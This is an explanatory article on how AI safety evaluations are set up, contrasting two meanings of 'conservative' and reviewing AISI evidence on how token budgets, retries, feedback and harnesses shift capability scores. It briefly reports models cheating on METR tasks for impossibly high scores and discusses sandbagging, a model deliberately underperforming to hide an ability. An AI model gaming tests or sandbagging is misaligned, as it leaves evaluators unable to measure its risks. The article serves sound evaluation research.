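# Conservative test setups in AI safety evaluations and comparison with earlier published results

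## What makes a safety test setup conservative?

An AI safety evaluation tests whether, and how, an AI model could cause harm. Developers run these tests before they release a model, as do government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and independent groups such as METR, a research non-profit. The results inform decisions about whether to release the model and what protections to put around it. Testers measure stand-ins for the harm, such as whether a model gives accurate laboratory advice or shortens the time a person needs to write a plan. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out in its explainer that a test for biological risk involves no biological attack.

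A result also depends on how the testers ran the test. A model with a command line and hours to work will often solve problems that the same model fails when it has one try and a short time limit. Testers sometimes call their setup "conservative", which can mean either that it may make a model look weaker than it is or that it may make the model look more dangerous than it is.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

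A capability test measures what a model can do when it tries, such as whether it can break into a simulated company network. A propensity test measures what a model tends to do in a given situation, whether or not anyone asked for it. In 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran propensity tests on its own models and OpenAI's. It found concerning behaviour from every model in its simulated environments, though it judged none of them "egregiously misaligned".

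Safeguard tests measure how well a model's protections hold against someone trying to get past them. In a test OpenAI reported in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a model's restrictions. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), capability tests assess whether a model needs safeguards, and red teaming, in which experts attack those safeguards, assesses whether they suffice. Uplift studies differ somewhat from both because they test a person and a model together, comparing how people do on a task with and without the model.

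When testers put in more effort, capability scores rise and refusal rates fall, because a better attacker succeeds at more jailbreaks. Most of the confusion about the word "conservative" concerns capability scores.

### The parts of a setup

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capability, argues that a claim about what a model can or cannot do is really about a testing configuration if the paper leaves out how the testers drew the ability out. The setup is everything about a test except the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) breaks a test into its components, from the name and version of the model to the metric. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models through five sets of hard tasks at AISI and recorded nearly every choice they made, so their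 paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, is a good source of real values for these components.

Results are hard to interpret unless testers specify the exact model version, even though the version is not strictly part of the setup. A product name is not precise enough. AISI received two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, both under that name. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) discloses that the company ran its full set of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests on an earlier, similar version of the model. It ran only limited extra tests on the final version, after general capability tests had shown no material change.

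Testers can also leave a model's safeguards on or switch them off. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a piece from the research organisation FAR.AI, calls a test without safeguards "pre-mitigation" and a test with them "post-mitigation". The choice affects a capability score because a refusal is scored the same as a failure. Testers who want to know what a model can do therefore often use a "helpful-only" version, which its developer trained not to refuse requests.

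The prompt is the text that presents a task to the model. It may be just a question, or it may also include worked examples or an instruction to break the problem into steps. Many current models also have a separate reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they work through a problem before replying. McFadyen and colleagues set it to "high" for OpenAI's models and "xhigh" for Anthropic's, and allowed 16,000 tokens of reasoning per call. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, and are often parts of words.

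Tools let the model act. In the AISI study, the models had a command line and a Python interpreter for the software and mathematics tasks, but no tools for the medical and general-knowledge questions. The harness, which some sources call a scaffold, is the software that connects a model to its tools, keeps its memory and lets it take repeated steps. McFadyen and colleagues used the same plain harness for every model, a loop in which the model reasons, acts, reads the result and repeats. Once a conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the earlier turns with the model's own summary of them.

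A budget limits all this activity. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, produced jointly with the security company Irregular, lists the usual forms as caps on steps, tokens, time or money. McFadyen and colleagues allowed between 5 and 30 million tokens per run in their main experiment, ten to a thousand times the common defaults.

"Attempts" can mean separate runs at a task, each from a clean start, or multiple answers submitted within one run, and reports do not always make clear which. McFadyen and colleagues allowed both, with five runs per task in each condition and up to 999 submissions per run. They also varied the feedback. In one condition the harness confirmed only that it had saved the answer, and in the other it returned whether the answer was right. TheKind of feedback in the second condition is realistic for only some crimes. An intruder trying a password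 learns at once whether it works, while someone following a bad laboratory protocol may not find out for weeks.

The last part of the setup is scoring. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but an essay answer needs a judge, either a person or another model. Scorers may give credit for partial progress or only for a finished task. If a run includes several submissions, they also have to decide which one counts. McFadyen and colleagues credited a run if any of its submissions was correct. On most of their task sets, solve rates fell when they counted only the first or the last submission.

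### Elicitation

Several of these choices concern elicitation, the field's term for the effort testers make to draw out what a model can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the common techniques: prompts that encourage planning, access to tools, a harness, picking the best of several answers, and groups of model copies that criticise each other's work. Further training on the type of task being tested is another technique, and usually the most laborious.

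A conservative setup uses standard settings and little elicitation. For example, when AISI tracks models' hacking ability over time, it gives every model a simple harness and at most 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare results across years. AISI acknowledges that this "understates what frontier models can do". It allows up to 100 million tokens in its tests on simulated networks.

A strong-elicitation setup is meant to reach the best performance that a capable user or attacker could get from the model. How strong the elicitation must be depends on the attacker's skill, knowledge and computing power, which differ between a lone amateur and a state agency. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors. The team probably outnumbers all the lone-wolf terrorists who might misuse a model, and its members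 are probably more skilled, so its best result can be used as a proxy for theirs, but not for what the whole open-source community could achieve.

Many tests fall between these extremes. METR (2024) proposed measuring what a model could do with a moderate amount of elicitation, without doing all of that work in advance. The evaluator does some basic elicitation, then examines the remaining failures and treats them differently depending on their type. The effect of elicitation varies by task, but it can be much larger than the difference between models. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* notes that METR once scored 0.51 with an older Anthropic model on research tasks where Anthropic scored 0.24 with that model's successor.

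### Two opposite meanings of one word

The first meaning of "conservative" is that an estimate probably understates a model's ability. AISI and Irregular used the word this way when they gave models much larger budgets on hacking tasks. They were estimating a model's horizon, which is how many hours of human work a task must represent before the model's success rate drops below one half. The horizon rose with larger budgets, which suggested to them that "previous estimates at lower budgets would be too conservative".

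*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, uses "conservative" in the same sense and treats this conservatism as a defect. The worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, so most risk evaluations are "conservatively biased toward underestimating worst case risks".

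In the second meaning, which is nearly the reverse of the first, a conservative estimate is one that errs toward overstating the danger. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how a developer might argue that its protections keep the risk from misuse low. The argument relies on a model of how amateurs would behave, and the paper says this model rests on assumptions "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative". One assumption is that amateurs who face safeguards will send the same requests, in the same order, as amateurs who face none, but will spend longer getting them through. Real amateurs might give up, so an estimate that ignores quitting will tend to be too high, which is the more tolerable error when arguing that the risk is low.

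Redwood Research uses "conservative" in this second sense. It defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that gives an upper bound on how badly a model could score on some measure of risk in deployment. To get the bound, developers replace the people and models they don't trust with stand-ins that are at least as dangerous. A result is "likely conservative" if it comes close enough to the model's true performance, with a margin for whatever the elicitation missed.

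These two uses of "conservative" conflict when evaluators decide whether to switch off a model's safeguards for a test. The Singapore document lists using helpful-only models as one way to *reduce* the conservative bias of evaluations. The writer of a safety case would call the same step *more* conservative, because it assumes that the attacker has already beaten the safeguards. Both uses are correct, so a reader who sees only "we used a conservative setup" cannot tell whether the result errs toward overstating or understating the risk.

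"Conservative" can also describe things other than test setups. A February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, since replaced, used the word for its danger thresholds, referring to where the company set them rather than how it tested. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) asks decision-makers to keep "conservative safety margins" because test results are lower bounds. Such a margin is a cautious decision that allows for measurements that may be too low, rather than a property of the test itself.

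### The claim decides which error is safe

Both meanings involve avoiding claiming too much, but they apply to different claims. A researcher who announces that a model can hack a network wants to avoid overstating its skill, while a developer who announces that a model is safe to release wants to avoid overstating its safety. A setup is therefore conservative with respect to a particular claim when its likely errors count against that claim.

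Let *C* be the highest score a model would get under any setup that a real user or attacker could put together. For most safety decisions, *C* is the number that matters. Leaving luck aside, a test with any one of these setups gives a score no higher than *C*. One test that scores 40 is therefore enough to show that *C* is at least 40, but no single score shows that *C* is at most 40 unless there are separate grounds for thinking that no other such setup would score higher.

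A modest test setup gives good evidence for a lower bound, which is a claim that a model can do at least a certain amount. If the model managed the task with a plain prompt and a small budget, an attacker with more resources should manage it too. The same setup gives almost no evidence for an upper bound, which is a claim that the model cannot do more than a stated amount under stated conditions. A strong-elicitation setup only begins to support an upper bound, which also needs arguments about what the testers did not try.

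Developers very often want the second type of claim. In its technical approach, Google DeepMind says it would typically use capability tests to argue that misuse is implausible because the model lacks the ability, so no protections are necessary. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a developer's own evaluation gives only a lower bound on the model's abilities, since outsiders may draw out abilities that the developer did not. It recommends that developers publish the figure as a lower bound, together with the elicitation conditions.

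*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that behavioural tests give no upper bound on a model's abilities unless the model cooperates, because it could be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. A model that hides an ability can behave exactly like a model without it, so anyone who argues from behaviour alone has to assume that the model was trying. This does not show that any particular model is hiding an ability, but it does show where the reasoning relies on an assumption that few reports state.

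An apparent limit on a model's abilities can be disproved within months. In September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the abilities it had observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra had broken into the network in every run it completed. The two findings do not contradict each other, because the targets and setups differed and Irregular had described only what it observed. But it would have been a mistake to read the September finding as a limit on what the model could do.

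### A worked example: 40, 52 and a threshold of 50

Suppose a developer has 100 hacking tasks and a rule that any model able to solve at least 50 of them gets extra protections before release. With one attempt per task and a small budget, a model solves 40. A second team gives the same model a larger budget and a better harness, and it solves 52.

If the 40 solves are genuine, the model can do those 40 tasks, and anyone who can reproduce the cheap, simple setup can get that much help from it. We can't conclude from this score that the model falls short of 50. The second team's result makes this obvious, but it would be true even without that result.

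Statistics cannot justify the stronger reading. If we treat the 100 tasks as a random sample from a larger pool, the usual 95% interval around a score of 40 runs from about 30 to just under 50. A developer could defensibly report that the model scored significantly below the threshold. But the interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling tasks, not how the model would score with a larger budget.

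The 52 proves that the model reaches the level of concern under at least one setup. For a rule about what the model is *able* to do, that settles the matter. The 40 does not cancel it, and averaging the two to get 46 would answer no question that anybody has. Three things remain open, though:

- Whether 52 is the most the model can do. A third team might get 60. The two existing results may even show more than 52 already: if only 35 tasks appear on both lists of solved tasks, the model has solved 57 different ones.
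- Whether the model would pass 50 on the larger pool of tasks. The interval around 52 runs from about 42 to 62, so a rule about the pool, as opposed to these 100 tasks, leaves the case undecided.
- Whether a member of the public could get the same help. If the second team switched the safeguards off, 52 describes an attacker who has already got past them. In the notation above, the setup may lie outside *A*, and then the score can exceed *C*.

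If the developer has only the score of 40, the accurate conclusion is that the model can solve at least 40 tasks and that the tests did not establish whether it can reach 50. Some companies have written this position into their rules. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds meant to go off before a model reaches the level of real concern. In the invented case, the modest test alone would have triggered an alert set at 35. When Google DeepMind cannot rule out that a model has reached the level of concern, it records that and applies protections accordingly. OpenAI similarly wrote in August 2026 that it could not rule out that the upcoming Astra model had reached "Critical", the most serious cyber level in its safety policy.

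Gemini 3 Pro's results are harder to interpret. The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set of hacking tasks, which met the alert threshold, but it solved none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached its critical level for cyber attacks. This conclusion puts an upper bound on the model's capability, so the 0 out of 13 result supports it only to the extent that the testers used strong elicitation.

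### When a modest score is not even a lower bound

All of this assumes that solving a task demonstrates the ability the task is meant to test. A modest setup does not guarantee that, because the usual ways of solving a task without that ability use hardly any of the model's budget.

The most obvious way a setup can fail to be conservative is through leaked test questions. CSET warns that scores rise artificially when a model has been exposed to the questions before the test, typically in its training data. Limits on attempts and tokens don't prevent this, because recalling an answer takes one attempt and a few tokens. If 12 of the 40 solved tasks in the example had published solutions that the model had memorised, only the other 28 would be evidence of real skill.

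Scoring can also reward the wrong behavior. METR reported in June 2025 that recent AI systems were trying to "cheat" on its tasks and getting impossibly high scores. A program that checks for a particular output will accept it however the model produced it. Scores can mislead even without cheating, though less severely. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) mentions models that always guess, which raises their accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions but makes their clinical advice worse.

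Luck is the third failure, and its effect grows with the number of runs. If the model in the example has a 5% chance per run of stumbling on a solution to each of the 60 tasks it failed, one run per task would yield about three lucky solves. With five runs per task and credit for any success, the expected number rises to about 14, enough to push a score of 40 past the threshold without any change in skill. McFadyen and colleagues guard against this by counting a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two of the independent runs. Under that rule, the expected number of lucky solves falls to between one and two.

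Whether to discount a lucky success depends on the claim. One success in five runs is weak evidence that a model can do something reliably, but it may be enough to show that a patient criminal could eventually succeed. An attacker who can try a thousand times, and can tell when an attempt has worked, can succeed even if each attempt has only a 5% chance of working.

### Which way each setting pushes

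The directions in the table are only tendencies. For instance, longer runs sometimes make a model do worse, and extra budget hardly changes results on some tasks.

| Setting | Effect on a capability score | What lies behind the change |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of the model | Usually lower | The released weights may be more capable |
| Safeguards on | Lower | Refusals count as failures |
| Bare prompt | Usually lower | The model gets no help with strategy or format |
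| Low reasoning effort | Usually lower | The model answers before it has worked the problem through |
| No tools | Lower on practical tasks | The model cannot run code or check its work |
| Simple harness | Usually lower | The model loses track of long tasks or recovers badly from errors |
| Small budget | Lower on long tasks | Runs end before the model finishes |
| Many attempts, any success counts | Higher | Persistence, mixed with luck |
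| Model learns whether each answer is right | Higher on some tasks | Fair only if an attacker would learn it too |
| A person clears obstacles for the model | Higher | The score belongs to the person and model together |
| Credit only for finished tasks | Lower | Partial progress disappears |
| Weak or absent defenders | Higher | The task is easier than the real one |
| Leaked answers | Higher | Memory |
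| Exploitable scoring | Higher | Success at the check and not at the task |

Real setups mix conditions that make an attack easier with conditions that make it harder, as Zero Energy shows. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes several that made the attack easier than it would be in life. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security team, human or AI, was there to respond. One Windows defence was off because it worked badly inside the simulation. A router configuration mistake also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Other conditions held the models back, because AISI thought a better harness, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results.

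The setup as a whole was therefore conservative in neither sense. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports AISI's position that the results show the models' minimum capabilities, not their upper limits. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Both are right, because the results show the least the models can do against this network, which had a router fault and no security team, and the same models may achieve less against a company that monitors its network.

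## How much do test settings change measured capability?

Changing a test setting can barely move a score or can double it, depending as much on the task as on the setting. The best controlled evidence is AISI's June 2026 study of inference compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on a task. McFadyen and colleagues kept the prompts and the harness fixed and varied how many tokens a model could use, how many times it could answer, and what feedback it received on each answer.

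### Six models, seven benchmarks

The main experiment covered three successive models each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). All six came out between May 2025 and March 2026, so they are older than the GPT-6 models that broke into Zero Energy.

Each model attempted five benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks and scoring rules. TerminalBench consists of command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Pro of changes to real software projects, FrontierMath of expert-level mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam of specialist questions from many academic fields. In HealthBench, models respond to medical conversations, and a grader marks the responses against criteria written by physicians. McFadyen and colleagues used the hard portion of HealthBench, and they removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam because a model with many tries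 could guess the answers.

The remaining two of the seven benchmarks test hacking. One is a set of 71 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. The other, The Last Ones, is a single simulated attack on a company network, divided into 32 steps. The researchers reused AISI's existing runs of ten models on the challenges, with budgets of up to 50 million tokens, and five models on the network attack, with up to 100 million. These runs used a different group of models, which were always told when they had succeeded, so the researchers included the runs only in the analyses of token budget and of progress between model generations.

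On the five main benchmarks, each model ran each task ten times, five times with feedback on whether its answers were right and five times without. With feedback, a run ended at the first fully correct answer. A run also ended when the model ran out of tokens, or when a separate model judged that the last three or more answers meant the same thing.

### The cumulative success curve

McFadyen and colleagues did not need to repeat the experiment at every budget. They noted how many tokens each run had used when it first produced a right answer, and from these counts they drew a cumulative success curve. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, the height of the curve at a budget of *t* tokens is

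*S*(*t*) = (runs with a right answer by token *t*) ÷ (all runs)

HealthBench gives partial credit, so each HealthBench run counts as zero until it reaches its best score, and as that score from then on.

Suppose a model makes five runs at one task, each with a budget of 10 million tokens. Four runs reach a right answer, after 0.4, 0.9, 3 and 8 million tokens, and the fifth never does. Then *S*(1 million) is 2/5, or 40%, *S*(5 million) is 60% and *S*(10 million) is 80%. A tester who stopped every run at 1 million tokens would have reported a success rate 40 points lower than one who used the full budget.

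Now suppose the third run gets no feedback, and after 4 million tokens the model replaces its right answer with a wrong one. That run still counts as a success, so *S*(5 million) stays at 60%. A curve built this way can never fall, so it cannot show when a model abandons a correct answer.

Both results in each comparison come from the same runs, so a lucky batch of runs or a change of model version cannot explain the difference between them. But the method assumes that a model with a 1-million-token limit would work just as it does in the first million tokens of a longer run.

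### What larger budgets added

For each main benchmark, the researchers compared the study's budget with the usual budget in published tests. The budget rose far more on some benchmarks than on others, so the last column of the table gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's budget (tokens) | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
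|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam gained about 12 points each, while the other three benchmarks barely changed. The small gains have different causes. HealthBench scores stayed flat even though the budget grew more than 600-fold. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may have lacked the medical knowledge, the grader may have been unable to recognise better answers, or the harness may have been poorly suited to the task.

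On TerminalBench, raising the budget from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens added 1.3 points. Published tests of the benchmark use a wide range of budgets, and the researchers measured the gain from the top of that range, so the budget rose by only about a third. Relative to that rise, the gain was nearly as steep as on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. The gain was larger from a lower starting point. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, success rates on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% when the budget went from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Most of the benefit on TerminalBench had already arrived by 7.3 million tokens, so the 1.3-point figure alone could mislead readers into thinking that budget doesn't matter there.

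The FrontierMath figure also warrants some caution because it is based on only 12 problems. Each is worth more than 8 points, so the average gain is about one and a half extra problems per model. The problems come from the public part of the benchmark, so some may also have been in the newer models' training data.

### Which models gained

The figures after the ± signs match the standard deviation of the gain across models. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, they are nearly as large as the averages. Since no gain can be negative, some models must have gained little and others far more than 12 points.

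Age explains part of the difference between models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving at larger token budgets. The pattern was strongest on the capture-the-flag challenges, where the researchers measured how many points each model gained per tenfold increase in tokens after it began to succeed. The rank correlation between this slope and the model's release date was 0.94, where 1 would mean that every newer model had a steeper curve than every older one. On Humanity's Last Exam the correlation was only 0.07, so newer models do not always gain more from extra tokens.

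McFadyen and colleagues also tested whether newer models solved tasks that older models could not, solved the same tasks more consistently, or solved them with fewer tokens. Newer models solved a larger share of tasks on all six benchmarks that had more than one task, and they were more consistent on all of these except HealthBench. Token savings were less uniform, with no significant change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

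This matters for safety tests because the tasks at the edge of a model's ability tend to be long. AISI points out that a fixed budget runs out on the longest tasks first, while shorter tasks still get a full attempt. It estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model it tested finished the attack on a budget below 30 million tokens. The Decoder reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's shorter hacking tasks only after passing 10 million tokens. A tester with a 10-million-token limit would have recorded all of these as failures, and the score would not have shown that the limit was the reason.

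### Repeated answers and feedback

The gains in the table don't include the effect of letting a model submit many answers in a run, which is a large difference between this study and ordinary practice. McFadyen and colleagues collected the published setups for these benchmarks, and every setup that specified a number of answers allowed only one. Their own models could submit many at both the small and the large budget. The benefit of repeated answers therefore has to be measured separately, by comparing the first answer in a run with the best result after many.

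| Benchmark | Gain from repeated answers, no feedback | Gain from repeated answers, with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 points | 7.5 points |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 points | 12.4 points |
| HealthBench | 12.7 points | 15.7 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 points | 16.0 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 points | 25.2 points |

SWE-Bench Pro scores, which had seemed unaffected by the budget, rise 13 to 16 points here, as do HealthBench scores. For this analysis, however, the researchers converted HealthBench's partial scores to passes and failures, with the median as the pass mark, so its points are not quite comparable to those in the earlier table.

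Models usually needed only a few answers to make 90% of the gain from extra answers. They needed at most three on FrontierMath and HealthBench, three or four on SWE-Bench Pro, and 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam. On TerminalBench, they needed 14 without feedback but only 5 with it, which suggests that feedback helped them decide when to stop or change course.

Telling a model whether it was right made a statistically significant difference to eventual success on only two benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. The published gains and ratios imply that the models' first answers on Humanity's Last Exam were right about 24% of the time. Allowing repeated answers raised this to about 33% without feedback and about 50% with it. A report could accurately give any of these three scores for the same models on the same questions.

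Scores obtained with feedback are relevant to an attacker who would also get feedback, as an intruder trying passwords does. McFadyen and colleagues consider feedback most realistic where something outside the model already checks the work, such as running code, a formal proof or the output of a tool. Open-ended expert questions fit that description poorly, because someone who could mark the answers would have little need to ask. The largest effect of feedback in the study therefore comes from the benchmark where an attacker is least likely to have it. The benefit of a bigger budget on Humanity's Last Exam also depends on feedback. The average gain of 11.9 points combines gains of 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without, and 8.3 is the better guide for a user who cannot check the answers.

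Some of the gain with feedback may also come from guessing. Removing the multiple-choice questions helps, but if the answer is a small whole number, a model can still find it by trying a dozen numbers and getting feedback after each wrong guess.

### One long run or ten short ones

Testers can also spend the same number of tokens in different ways. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single long run with ten separate runs that each had a tenth of the tokens, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting 5 million tokens into ten runs of 500,000 raised the share of questions solved from 41.7% to 60.6%. On HealthBench, the share rose from 50.1% to 78.4%. The gains were much smaller on the three benchmarks that involve long work on a computer, at 6 percentage points on TerminalBench and 3 each on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro.

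Ten attempts also give an unreliable grader ten chances to accept a wrong answer, so the researchers had two stronger models re-mark a sample from Humanity's Last Exam. The original grader had accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers, far too few to explain a 19-point gain. It had also rejected 12% of the right answers, so if anything the scores on that benchmark are a little low.

Splitting a token budget across several short runs helps only when each run has enough tokens to make progress. Ten short runs overtook one long run only when the total reached 9 or 10 million tokens on FrontierMath and 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Three of the newer models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6) did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one, even at the full budget. A test description such as "10 million tokens per task" is therefore incomplete unless it also says how the tokens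 were split across runs.

### What kind of lower bound this is

McFadyen and colleagues call their results a "conservative lower bound" on what simple, repeatable methods can achieve with more compute. They are conservative in the first sense described earlier, meaning that the true figure is probably higher. They did not tailor the harness to any benchmark, and they left out more elaborate methods, such as having a model explore several branches at once and use a checker to decide which to pursue. A flat curve under these conditions shows that these methods did not help, but a better harness might still produce a gain.

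The reported scores are a safe lower bound for a user who can recognise a correct answer, but they may be too high for a user who has to trust the model's last answer. The study credits a run if any of its answers is right, even though without feedback nobody has told the model or the user which one that is. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer, HealthBench scores fell the most, because models often found a good answer and then abandoned it. SWE-Bench Pro scores did not fall at all. In a small pilot, having a language model pick the best answer recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

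### From 10 million to 100 million tokens

The study's gains were smaller on benchmarks where models either finish early or get stuck. In attacks on simulated networks, models have so far kept improving with larger budgets. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an AISI evaluation in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on these networks by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget.

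OpenAI does not specify whether the 59% is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. If a model completes 10 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones with 10 million tokens, a relative gain of 59% would take it to about 16 steps, and a gain of 59 percentage points would take it to about 29. The wording "improved performance by up to 59%" normally describes a relative gain. That is also the more cautious reading, since it implies a smaller improvement from any starting score below 100%. Under either reading, 59% is the largest gain observed, so it should not be applied to models in general.

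Of the five models in McFadyen and colleagues' data for The Last Ones, three were still improving at 100 million tokens and two had levelled off. The oldest of the five, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seems to have levelled off because it could get no further in the task. The newest, Claude Mythos Preview, levelled off at a high average number of steps, though short of the full 32.

A budget of 100 million tokens costs a modest amount of money. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of about $80 for AISI's earlier published runs on The Last Ones. If one attempt in ten succeeded at that price, an attacker could expect to pay about $800 per success. OpenAI recommends that evaluators consider this expected cost alongside the success rate.

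### Changing the harness

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long run the harness has to drop or condense older material. AISI's harness condensed it into summaries, a method called compaction. McFadyen and colleagues never switched compaction off, so their results do not show how much it contributes.

OpenAI compared harnesses with and without compaction on its own simulated networks and found that GPT-5.5 performed better when compaction kept the relevant details. It concluded that a harness without compaction would understate what some models can do. This is probably because a model that has forgotten which passwords it found two hours ago has to find them again or give up, so extra tokens help it much less.

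The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, provides an example outside hacking. Its CORE-Bench test measures whether an agent can reproduce published research results from the accompanying code and data. OpenAI notes that switching the harness to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, changed both the measured performance and the cost. Leaderboard rankings therefore depend partly on how well each model fits the harness, and a standard harness can suit one developer's models better than another's.

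These two comparisons show that the harness affects scores, but neither gives a figure that applies to other tests. A larger calculation includes one attempt at such a figure, which puts the effect of the harness at nearly half the score.

### Multiplying the losses

*Frontier Lag* estimates how much measured capability falls when a test gets many settings wrong at once. It starts from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for a model to fix, and applies nine downgrades in turn, such as a weaker harness and no tools. For each downgrade, the paper estimates the fraction of the score that remains. The two largest losses come from the weaker harness, which leaves 0.53 of the score, and the removal of tools, which leaves 0.69. Multiplying all nine fractions gives about 0.123, which reduces the score from 80.8% to 9.9%.

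An evaluator could miss most of what a model can do through choices that are each defensible as a minor compromise, because the losses compound. If each of nine settings keeps 95% of the score, 63% remains, and if each keeps 90%, only 39% remains.

The inputs to the 9.9% figure are much less reliable than the arithmetic. Only three of the nine fractions come from direct measurements on this benchmark, and all three also involve a switch to an older model (from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4, then to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then to Claude 3.5 Sonnet), so part of the apparent loss from poor settings comes from using a worse model. The other six are estimated from the closest public experiments, and the one for tools relies on a comparison between different developers' models. The paper describes its end point as stylised and makes no claim about how far any individual study falls short.

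Multiplying also assumes that the settings are independent, meaning that each downgrade removes the same fraction of the score whatever the other settings are. When the fractions come from separate experiments, their product is reliable only if this assumption holds. It would be unnecessary if someone had taken one model, removed one setting after another and measured the score after each step, because each fraction would then start from the score where the last step ended. *Frontier Lag* acknowledges that assuming independence is a simplification.

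Results from Humanity's Last Exam allow a rough test of how much settings change measured capability. Models solved about 50% of the questions with both repeated answers and feedback.

- Taking away feedback alone leaves about 33%, a retained fraction of 0.66.
- Taking away repeated answers alone leaves about 24%, a retained fraction of 0.48.
- Multiplying the two fractions predicts a score of about 16% with neither.

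The actual score with neither retries nor feedback is about 24%. Feedback on an answer can't help a model that gets no second try, so once retries are removed, removing feedback doesn't lower the score further. Multiplying the two reductions counts the same loss twice and overstates the shortfall.

Multiplying the retained fractions can also understate the total loss. *Frontier Lag* gives the example of a large compute budget making up for the lack of a harness that coordinates several copies of a model. Suppose a model scores 80% with either or both of these and 40% with neither. Removing one at a time leaves the score at 80%, so both retained fractions are 1 and their product predicts no loss, but removing both halves the score. Multiplication exaggerates the total loss when settings only work together and understates it when they can replace each other, and a list of nine settings will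 usually contain some of both kinds.

Other results from AISI's study also suggest that a setting's effect depends on the other settings and on the model. A bigger budget added nearly twice as many points on Humanity's Last Exam with feedback as without it. Splitting a budget into ten runs hurt performance when the total was small and helped when it was large, so no single fraction could describe the effect of splitting. Newer models often gain more from a large budget, so a fraction measured on Claude 3.5 Sonnet may be wrong for Opus 4.6.

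*Frontier Lag* also considers a model in which each setting caps the score and the lowest cap determines it. Improving any other setting then has no effect until the lowest cap rises. With the same inputs, the harness would set the lowest cap, and the downgraded model would score about 43% (0.53 of 80.8%). The same evidence thus gives 10% or 43%, depending on the assumption, and both are well below 81%. It would be reasonable to cite the estimate as a warning that a weak setup can hide a great deal of ability, but not to divide a published score by 0.123 to estimate the model's true ability. Testing Opus 4.6 once with all nine downgrades in place would settle the figure directly for that model and benchmark.

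## Do test settings also change how safely a model behaves?

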